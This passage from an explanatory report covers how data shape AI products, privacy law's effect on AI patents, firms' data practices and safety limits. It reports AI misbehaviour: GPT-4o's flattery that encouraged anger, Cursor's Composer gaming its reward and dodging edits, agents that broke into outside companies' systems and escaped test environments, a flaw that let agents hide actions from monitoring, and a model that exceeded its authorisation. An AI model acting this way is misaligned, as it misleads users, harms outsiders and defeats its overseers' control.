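| The firm had useful political connections | Left out Beijing and Shanghai, then contracts in the firm's home province |
| The firm learned to manage large datasets | Adjusted for how much data-management software it had already produced |

Output before the contract did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the effect remained in all the other tests. Data are therefore the most likely explanation, although the researchers counted cameras and did not see what data each firm received or kept.

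This is good evidence that extra data lead a firm to build more products. It is also some evidence that data affect which products a firm builds, because firms with data-rich contracts released more software for recognising faces in video, the kind that needs the most data. But Beraja and colleagues did not measure work on data-saving methods, so their results can't show whether firms neglected it. The results also don't show whether society gained overall, since the product count doesn't include the privacy of people whose faces the cameras recorded on the street.

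### Less data: the GDPR and AI patents

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. A company that uses personal data must have a legal basis, such as the person's consent, state its purpose in advance, and use no more data than that purpose requires. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. Foreign companies that target people in the EU must also comply. The GDPR mostly makes personal data more expensive and risky to use, and does not ban any particular use outright.

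Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, tested whether this changed the kind of AI that companies invent. They sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the methods need. They classed deep learning, in which large networks learn patterns from many examples, as data-intensive. Data-saving methods included hand-written rules, synthetic data and transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another.

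Over the 2010s, inventors moved strongly towards data-intensive methods. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones than before. EU-based firms accounted for most of this change. Overall AI patenting in the EU also appears to have fallen, and established companies became more dominant.

The shift toward data-saving patents was small. Gaskell's *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes the researchers as saying that EU applicants increased data-saving patents by 1.6 percentage points and reduced data-intensive ones by 1.5 points. Martin and von Grafenstein's *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review published in February 2026, gives the same figures as percentages and also reports a 1.1% fall in EU firms' total AI patenting. It adds that American companies kept a wide lead even in data-saving patents.

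In a student thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, Rydfors compared AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those in Canada and Israel and found no statistically significant change in their number or type. With only five countries, though, the comparison could easily miss a change of one or two percent.

Frey and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence that the cost of data affects which AI methods people invent. Its direction is what the theory of directed technical change predicts if data-saving methods are a good substitute for data. If the result is right, the next question is why such a well-known law had so little effect.

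### How much data did firms lose?

One reason is that the GDPR did not make data very scarce, at least online. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of European news sites. Before the law, these sites gave each European visitor about 87 third-party cookies, which are small files that let outside companies follow people between websites. The number fell to about 32 just after the law took effect, then rose to about 58. Other studies found that tracking recovered almost completely. Companies designed consent forms that steered people towards agreeing, and regulators mostly tolerated this. The small shift in patents is therefore weak evidence about what developers would do if they really lost access to user data.

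The law also affected companies differently depending on whether they already had customers. In another study in the review, a well-known company asked its customers for consent again after the GDPR. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let the company share their data with others. An established company can therefore keep collecting data from its own users, while a new one has trouble getting data from anyone else.

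Research on a California privacy law that restricts data trading found a similar pattern. Once the law was in place, companies selling voice-controlled AI products that had large stores of their own data invested more, and had bigger gains in customer satisfaction and financial performance, than those with less.

A privacy law could have opposite effects on two sellers of AI office assistants. A start-up that can't buy usage records has more reason to try synthetic data, while a company with millions of users has more reason to collect its own records, because its competitors can no longer buy similar data. This may be why Frey and colleagues found both a shift towards methods that need less data and a stronger position for established firms.

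### Storage, apps and investment

Patents are an indirect measure of how much data companies use. In *Data Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues measured it more directly, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. They estimate that the GDPR led EU firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less processing than comparable American firms. That is about 13% less data stored per unit of processing, which would make their production less data-intensive.

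Martin and von Grafenstein reject this conclusion. EU firms' cloud use kept growing, but more slowly than American firms' use, and between 2018 and 2020 investment in AI more than doubled in the United States while it stagnated in Europe. The investment boom in the example above creates the same problem. Manufacturers also had the largest drop in storage, 40%, although software and service companies probably use more personal data.

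They also object that the GDPR regulates processing as well as storage, so there is no reason to think it made storage more expensive relative to processing. This objection is less convincing, because a company that keeps a customer's record has to protect it and be able to find and delete it, even if the company never analyses it. But the results for manufacturers are hard to attribute to privacy law, and they make the 26% estimate unreliable.

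The evidence on mobile apps has similar problems. According to Silicon Continent, a newsletter about the European economy, Janssen and colleagues (2022) concluded that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps off the market and halved the number of new ones. The remaining apps became somewhat less intrusive. But the study used apps from Google's Play Store, and Martin and von Grafenstein cite critics who point out that Google was deliberately removing low-quality apps at the time. Apple's store did not lose apps on a comparable scale, and Europe provided less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue, so a European law alone is unlikely to have removed a third of the apps.

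The findings on venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, have held up better. According to Silicon Continent, Jia and colleagues (2021) estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of monthly deals in the EU by 26.1% compared with the United States and by 34.2% compared with the rest of the world. Martin and von Grafenstein report that several papers found drops of about 22 to 25% compared with the United States, mostly because American investors became less active. They say these large figures still need confirmation.

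Both accounts report a greater effect on companies that depend more on data. If they are right, the GDPR affected which designs got funding as well as how many did. An investor who avoids a start-up because its product needs personal data can prevent that product from being built, and patent records will not show that this happened.

### Did the law suppress innovation?

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) found no absolute fall in EU patenting after the GDPR or after two other major sets of EU rules, on climate and on AI. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, they argue that the GDPR does not hold back European technology, contrary to what its critics say.

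For the GDPR, Tomić and Dragičević counted patents in computer security and cryptography. These grew by 23% in the EU between 2015–17 and 2019–22, compared with 47% in the United States. Among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. They treat these patents as higher in quality, though the filter measures international cooperation more directly than quality.

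The result does not contradict Frey and colleagues. Patents can increase and still be fewer than they would have been without a law, as they were for the affected firms in the invented example. Security patents are a poor test of whether a privacy law suppresses AI, because companies need security technology to comply with such a law. One of Tomić and Dragičević's checks also raises doubts about whether the EU and the comparison countries were following similar trends before the GDPR.

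Their figures for AI patents look more relevant, but they compare 2021 with 2016–20 to study the EU's AI Act, which was only a proposal in 2021, and the earlier period includes years both before and after the GDPR. The EU's count in 2021 was 98% above its 2016–20 average, while the American count was 79% above. European AI patenting was growing so fast that a GDPR effect of about 1% would have been minor by comparison.

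Tomić and Dragičević also calculate that strict regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each explain much more. The index they use measures product market regulation in general, so the 2% is not an estimate of the GDPR's effect, but it is a reason for caution about blaming privacy law for all of Europe's difficulties.

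Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects but concluded that the GDPR does significant harm to innovation. Much of their evidence comes from surveys of German companies. In a 2024 survey by the trade association Bitkom, 52% said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. In another that year, by the research institute ZEW, 24% of companies in the information sector said it hindered or prevented AI use, up from 13% in 2020. The difference between the two surveys suggests that the results depend heavily on who runs the survey and which companies they ask. A company may also blame the law for a project it would have abandoned anyway.

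Estimates of what companies actually did are mostly smaller. An analysis of German firms up to 2020 found no overall fall in innovation. Sales of products that were new to the firm but not the market rose by 1.8%, while sales of entirely new products fell by 0.9%. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that firms were partly redesigning existing products to comply with the law. They warn that most estimates stop around 2021, so they would miss an effect that builds over time.

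The GDPR also gives some evidence of what restricting data costs companies. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) studied 276,638 patenting firms outside the EU, measuring each firm's exposure to the GDPR by the share of its industry's output that went to EU consumers. Among technology firms, greater exposure was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits but no fall in sales. The loss shrank after about a year, which suggests that much of it was the one-time cost of new systems. Smaller companies bore most of the burden. Frey and Presidente do not claim to have proved that the GDPR caused these changes, and they did not count the benefits to privacy.

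If sales did not fall, customers probably did not find the products much worse. This counts slightly against the restriction claim, but we would also expect it if companies kept collecting nearly as much data as before.

*Uncertainty and Investments in Data and R&D* (2025) studies Italian firms between 2002 and 2024, treating the GDPR as an outside influence on how much data they had. It concludes that more data led firms to invest more in research, and that research raised productivity only in data-intensive firms. If so, data and research reinforce each other, which would give companies with a lot of data even more reason to develop methods that use it. But the approach works only if the GDPR affected research only by changing how much data firms had. Frey and Presidente found that some firms spent more on research to comply with the law, so it probably affected research in other ways too.

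### What patents miss, and what language models changed

A patent doesn't show whether anyone sells the invention. Companies may also keep their best methods secret, especially ways of choosing and cleaning training data, which competitors can't see. A firm could patent a data-saving method and still record every customer. Beraja and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting software releases, but a release doesn't show how much data a product collects.

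The patents Frey and colleagues studied end in 2021, before ChatGPT made large language models widely popular, and the study's categories fit the newer industry less well. Suppose a provider trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a travel agency adapts it with 1,000 examples of good answers. The agency's method would count as data-saving because it uses transfer learning, even though the product depends on the provider's 15 trillion tokens. Synthetic data would also count as data-saving, even if the model that wrote it learned from the web. A rise in data-saving patents could therefore mean that data collection had moved to a few large providers rather than declined.

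The data also differ. Chinese firms needed video of faces, and the companies that the GDPR affected most before 2021 often relied on records of their own customers. A language model learns mainly from public text, where personal information is mixed in with everything else and the developer has no practical way to ask everyone for consent. Companies may also respond to a regional law by withholding a product from that region instead of redesigning it. Tomić and Dragičević mention that Meta and Apple complained about EU regulation in 2024 in connection with releasing new AI models and features in Europe.

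The theory of directed technical change should still apply, but the effect could be much larger where synthetic data are a good substitute, or much smaller if providers can train elsewhere and sell the same model everywhere.

### EU proposals to loosen the rules

The Digital Omnibus, an EU proposal still under consideration in February 2026, would make personal data easier to use. It would clarify what counts as personal data, which matters for AI training because the GDPR does not apply to data outside that definition. It would also revise the rules for sensitive data, such as medical records, and move rules about data from people's devices, including cookies, from an older and stricter law into the GDPR.

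Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about how far reform should go. Martin wants much looser limits on collecting, using and sharing data, and thinks other laws could deal better with harms such as social media addiction. Von Grafenstein thinks the GDPR already allows more than companies realise. In his view, most statistical analysis can rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, and the law's allowances for research cover private companies too. He would focus on making the rules clearer and easier to apply. A company training a commercial model might still be unsure which of these allowances it could use, and that uncertainty can discourage it as much as a ban would.

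If the EU loosens the rules, researchers could test Frey and colleagues' result in reverse by checking whether European developers return to data-intensive methods. The return might be larger than the original shift, because companies now have better methods for turning personal data into products. Martin and von Grafenstein want rigorous evaluation of any new law's wider social effects as well as its economic ones. For AI training, that would mean measuring what data companies collect and what happens to the people it describes, as well as counting patents.

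## Company practice: how the need for data shows in the products sold

AI companies' terms and technical posts show more directly than patents how the companies use customers' data. They show what a company allows itself to collect and, in a few cases, how the data changed a product, although each company decides what to publish.

### Who has to ask

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its written policies did not mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot.

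Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers and similar details before training, and excluded uploaded files and data from users under 18. Meta offered no clear way to opt out. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Microsoft also trained on data from its search engine and news site, and Meta trained on posts and photos but not private messages.

Anthropic had been the exception, because until September 2025 it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic could now train on chats unless the user turned the setting off. Anthropic also began keeping new chats for five years if the user allowed training, compared with 30 days otherwise, and said this would help with safety as well as model development. According to ConductAtlas, the privacy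 policy that took effect in January 2026 has the same opt-out rule, and Anthropic may still train on conversations flagged for safety review after a user has opted out.

The default setting for training on chats matters because most users never change it. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and one in ten ever changes the setting. The company can then train on the chats of at most one million people if users have to opt in, but at least nine million if they have to opt out, even though users' views on privacy are the same in both cases.

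Anthropic gave up a promise that distinguished it from its competitors, so it presumably expected the chats to be worth more than any customers it would lose. This is good evidence that developers value usage records, but it doesn't show that the records led Anthropic to build a different kind of model.

Businesses get better data terms than consumers. King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude business customers' data from training, and OpenAI does so unless an organisation opts in. A hospital that buys 5,000 accounts at $300 each a year pays the seller $1.5 million annually and has lawyers to review the contract. A consumer who objects can cancel a subscription worth $240 a year, but has no payment to withdraw if she uses the free version.

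The hospital may also lose little by withholding its data. If it uses a model already trained on data from millions of consumers, it gets much of the benefit of that data without contributing its own. A seller can therefore offer privacy to some customers and still build models that need large amounts of data.

### How user ratings helped produce a flatterer

Experiments have found that people rate flattering replies highly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on such ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

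OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, using several scores to judge each answer. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

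An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 8 | 7 |
| User-rating score | 6 | 9 |
| Combined, with 10% weight on user ratings | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Combined, with 30% weight on user ratings | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Once user ratings count for more than 25%, training favours flattery, although the main score still prefers the honest answer.

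OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was encouraging anger and impulsive decisions as well as flattering people. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

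In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when trial users like the model.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, its account is more credible than most of what companies publish about themselves, because the company was admitting a mistake. The quick withdrawal shows that a company will sometimes give up a feature that scored well with users. But this flattery was obvious within days, and a milder version could have passed the same tests and stayed in the product.

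### A coding assistant that learns from every keystroke

Cursor, a program for writing software, depends much more openly on its own usage records. Its Tab feature predicts what a programmer will do next and offers a suggestion she can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trained Tab on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so the company had plenty of these decisions to train on.

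In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75 points, a rejected one costs it 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

A suggestion's expected score is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance is worth 0.15 points, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The model therefore learns to withhold suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted.

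The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work, and had far fewer bad ones to ignore. Here the training signal largely matched the customers' interest.

The method also influenced how Cursor builds and releases its products, because each training step needs reactions to the latest version of the model and Cursor therefore has to send users new versions frequently. Collecting enough reactions to Tab took one and a half to two hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Cursor released new versions of Composer as often as every five hours. In tests against the existing version, users kept the new version's edits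 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

AI companies rarely publish comparisons between a model trained on customers' records and one trained without them. These figures come close, but the improved version also had more training, and some other data might have helped as much. Cursor uses real customers because Jackson and colleagues can simulate a computer fairly well but find it much harder to simulate the person using it, so synthetic data are still a poor substitute for usage records in this kind of learning.

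Composer also learned to score well without helping users. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were declining and changed the reward.

Asking a clarifying question before acting is often right, and Cursor says it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a reward based on what users do next can't easily separate useful caution from avoidance, so a company that tunes the reward to restore the number of edits may reduce both.

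### What each source of revenue rewards

How a company charges affects which behaviour it wants from a product. Suppose that answering a message costs the company 2 cents.

| Source of revenue | Monthly profit if a user sends 100 messages | Monthly profit if she sends 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20 a month | $18 | $16 |
| Usage fee of 5 cents a message | $3 | $6 |
| Advertising worth 3 cents a message | $1 | $2 |
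| Advertising worth 4 cents, because the company also uses her past chats | $2 | $4 |

A company that sells subscriptions wants users to keep subscribing but would prefer that they use the product less. A company that charges by usage earns more when its assistant takes on more work, and also when the assistant takes more steps than it needs. A company that sells advertising earns more from long conversations and detailed knowledge of the user. In this example, one extra cent from better targeting doubles its profit, so it has a particular reason to keep what people tell it.

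OpenAI now uses all three sources of revenue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. But by an estimate from early 2025, only about 5% of users paid. In February 2026, the company began testing ads on its free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. Users can turn personalisation off. Those on the free plan can also opt out of ads, but then get fewer messages a day.

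By 21 October, ChatGPT advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, a Reuters report in The Standard. In August, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. Insider.gr's *OpenAI* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at the time at one billion, so this was about $1 a year per user, compared with $96 a year for a Go subscription. Revenue per person who saw advertisements was higher, because they were then available in only about 40 countries. Even so, OpenAI could earn much more from each free user, and more personal targeting is one way to do it.

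OpenAI has promised not to use some of the most profitable ways to run ChatGPT. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements never influence answers, that OpenAI never sells users' data to advertisers, and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. Outsiders can check where advertisements appear and whether they are labelled, but they have no good way to check what OpenAI optimises for.

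OpenAI is already adding features to ChatGPT for advertisers. The Standard reports that in September OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes picture ads beside the image generator and connections that let advertisers send OpenAI records of what customers did next. These features support the claim about data dependence, because advertising gives OpenAI new uses for conversations and new sources of data. They are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers are biased.

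Meta, which already had a large advertising business, went further and gave users less choice. Since 16 December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to select advertisements and other content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for boots. It says it does not use conversations about religion, health, politics and several other sensitive subjects to target advertisements. Users cannot opt out, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*, though WhatsApp conversations are excluded unless a person has linked the accounts.

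Data now also flow in the other direction. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) announced in June that information other businesses send to Meta can affect what its assistant tells a user. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reports that the change was due to begin in July in the United States and several other countries and covers data about purchases and games. Meta says it isn't collecting anything new, which may be true, but a record becomes more valuable when a company finds another use for it, as the economics of non-rival data would predict.

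Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that Meta records what users tell the assistant about other people. This means that people who never use the assistant are also affected. It is the externality from the example of Ana and Ben, in which one person's data expose another.

Génération-NT's *Meta utilise vos conversations IA pour vous cibler avec de la publicité* says that Meta uses AI conversations for advertising, but not in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and attributes the exception to their privacy laws. If so, strict rules have kept data from the same assistant out of Meta's advertising system in those places. Meta has said it hopes to extend the practice everywhere, so the exemption may be temporary.

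### Apple's limits

Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it has less reason to collect conversations. King and colleagues list it among companies that do not train their AI on user data. In 2024, Apple introduced AI features that run on the phone where possible, using a model of about three billion parameters. Harder requests go to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to process requests without storing them or letting its staff read them.

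In March 2025, Apple postponed the most ambitious of these features, a version of its assistant Siri that would use personal information and act across different apps. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models. Privacy may have made Apple's own products uncompetitive, but these events alone do not show that it did.

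Privacy probably did put Apple at a disadvantage. A model small enough to run on a phone holds less knowledge than one in a data centre, and a company that doesn't keep conversations can't retrain on them as Cursor does. But Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the new Siri was delayed because its first design was not reliable enough and Apple had to move to another one. His explanation is not decisive, because a company would rather blame engineering than a privacy policy it advertises.

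The agreement with Google is better evidence. Apple said that its AI features would still run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute. If the rules for handling customers' requests had been the main obstacle, using another company's model would not have removed it. Apple seems to have lacked a good enough general model, which could be due to its spending on computing, its staff or its management as much as to a lack of user data.

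The agreement also complicates Apple's position. According to King and colleagues, Google trains on its own users' chats by default. Apple can therefore keep its promise to its own customers while benefiting from a model that may have been trained on the chats of Google's users.

### Paying for data, or making it

Developers have several ways to get training material without recording their customers, including licensing it. King and colleagues write that developers signed licensing agreements because they had already scraped as much English text from the web as they could. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI say they license data, and Google reportedly licenses posts from the forum Reddit.

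The largest payment so far came in September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A federal judge had ruled that June that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that fair use did not cover building a library of pirated copies.

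Anthropic's settlement payment was for piracy, and it came to around 2.3 cents a token if a book contains about 130,000 tokens. At that price, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $350 billion, and every developer would be looking for data-saving designs. Under the judge's reasoning, however, a developer can buy one ordinary copy of a book, scan it and train on it for a tiny fraction of that price. The settlement therefore gives companies a strong reason to acquire books legally but only a weak one to use fewer of them. Licensing likewise changes who gets paid. It also favours large companies, since a start-up can scrape the web but may not be able to afford a publisher's archive.

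Paying experts to write tasks can do more to reduce dependence on data. Suppose an accountant who charges $100 an hour spends three hours preparing a set of messy books and a program that checks whether a model has corrected them. The task costs $300, far more than a stored conversation. But the model can attempt it a thousand times and learn from each attempt, which brings the cost to 30 cents per attempt, excluding computing. If the accountant invents the books, the task requires no private records.

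Developers can also generate such tasks automatically. For later versions of Composer, Cursor deleted features from working programs, had the model rebuild them, and checked the results with the programs' existing tests. Such tests can't measure whether a programmer would have found the result annoying, so Cursor uses its usage records for that.

To improve its writing tools without collecting customers' emails, Apple generates artificial emails and sends them to the devices of customers who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of the owner's real emails and reports which artificial one is most similar, adding random noise to protect the owner's privacy. From these reports, Apple learns what typical emails look like. The method greatly reduces what the company collects, but it still depends on having millions of customers whose devices can take part.

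## Company practice: when developers kept, loosened or added safety limits

A company that finds a safety limit expensive can keep it, loosen it or replace it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development but, in the same week, refused to remove two limits on military use. Later that year, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training after its agents got out of their test environments. These cases show which limits companies were willing to keep even when doing so was expensive, although most of the explanations come from the companies.

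### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to adopt stricter safeguards as capabilities became more dangerous. In May 2025, it activated the policy's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post about its later rewrite of the policy, the company did this alone and at "reasonable costs".

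Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards. But some stricter measures for more capable models, such as security against theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress into one, in two situations:

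- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then delays until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It then delays until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is where race models predict a lot of risk-taking.

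Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reports. The first race game partly supports him, because in that game one lab's caution does little when the other lab is Fast.

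The new commitments amount to matching competitors' caution, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

Anthropic also gives two practical reasons. First, it found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Second, some of the planned safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes RAND's strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

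Holden Karnofsky, the early proponent of tool AI, now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the old policy gave the company the wrong incentives. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have required a pause of several years, so anyone unsure had a reason to decide it hadn't.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic may have removed a rule that was distorting its judgment, as he argued, or it may have moved a limit because it was about to reach it. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do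 for models of that kind.

### Counting the company's pain and everyone's risk

Karnofsky thinks safety policies should aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". An example with invented numbers shows the rule's uses and limits.

| | Reduction in the risk of a disaster | Cost to the company | Reduction per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for dangerous requests | 2 percentage points | $50 million | 4 points |
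| Security against hostile states | 3 percentage points | $3 billion | 0.1 points |

The rule strongly favours the filter and is a sensible way to allocate a fixed budget, but it doesn't determine how large the budget should be. If a disaster would cost outsiders $1 trillion, the security project is worth $30 billion to them, ten times what it costs the company. Karnofsky replies that very expensive requirements create a backlash inside companies and lead staff to follow the letter of a rule without serving its purpose. He may be right about how companies behave, but that doesn't reduce the loss to outsiders.

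In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies the release will not get the same reaction. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies since 2023, and some may now weaken theirs. Williams and Freund also argue that if the real problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

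They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The company used to start with strict plans that it could relax if others were careless, but it now starts with looser plans and tightens them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. In return, it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

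Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work. A revision in April 2026 partly addressed this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews of these reports. Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The July version, the latest listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a separate appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

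The rewrite supports the selection claim more directly than most evidence about companies, because Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for weakening a constraint. But it doesn't show that competition was the only reason, since a company with no competitors would also have had a problem with security that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Training pauses after break-ins

The largest interruptions of 2026 followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to release and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August.

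In a second incident, in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed without internet access.

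If a company used $20 billion worth of computing a year for training and could do nothing else with it, an eleven-day pause would waste about $600 million, or 3% of the annual total. The actual cost to OpenAI is unknown and could have been lower, since chips that aren't training a model can do other work. The pause covered training and internal use, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from selling the models it had already released. OpenAI also used the pause to fix faults that could have caused it further embarrassment and legal trouble.

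The remaining risk falls largely on outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in its training. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

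Anthropic had a similar problem, disclosing in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### A restricted model and a shelved one

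OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of its cybersecurity capabilities. On 1 September, the company classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in that area under its own safety policy. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

Honest security researchers outside that group lose a tool that could help them find flaws before criminals do. OpenAI also loses some sales, though perhaps only for a while, because it plans to widen access to approved users. Restricting release costs a company less revenue than removing the ability from the model, since it can still sell the ability to customers it trusts. But outsiders may find it hard to tell a safety limit from an expensive product tier. One test is whether the company rejects customers who are willing to pay but fail its checks.

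Later in September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This was one of the more expensive decisions of the year, because OpenAI gave up or postponed the revenue from a new product.

The decision is also hard to classify as ethical or commercial. A model that exceeds its authority can harm strangers, but it also annoys customers, as the office assistant's wrong payments would, so both the company and the strangers have an interest in preventing it. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that obeyed its customers perfectly and harmed only other people.

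### A buyer that punished a limit

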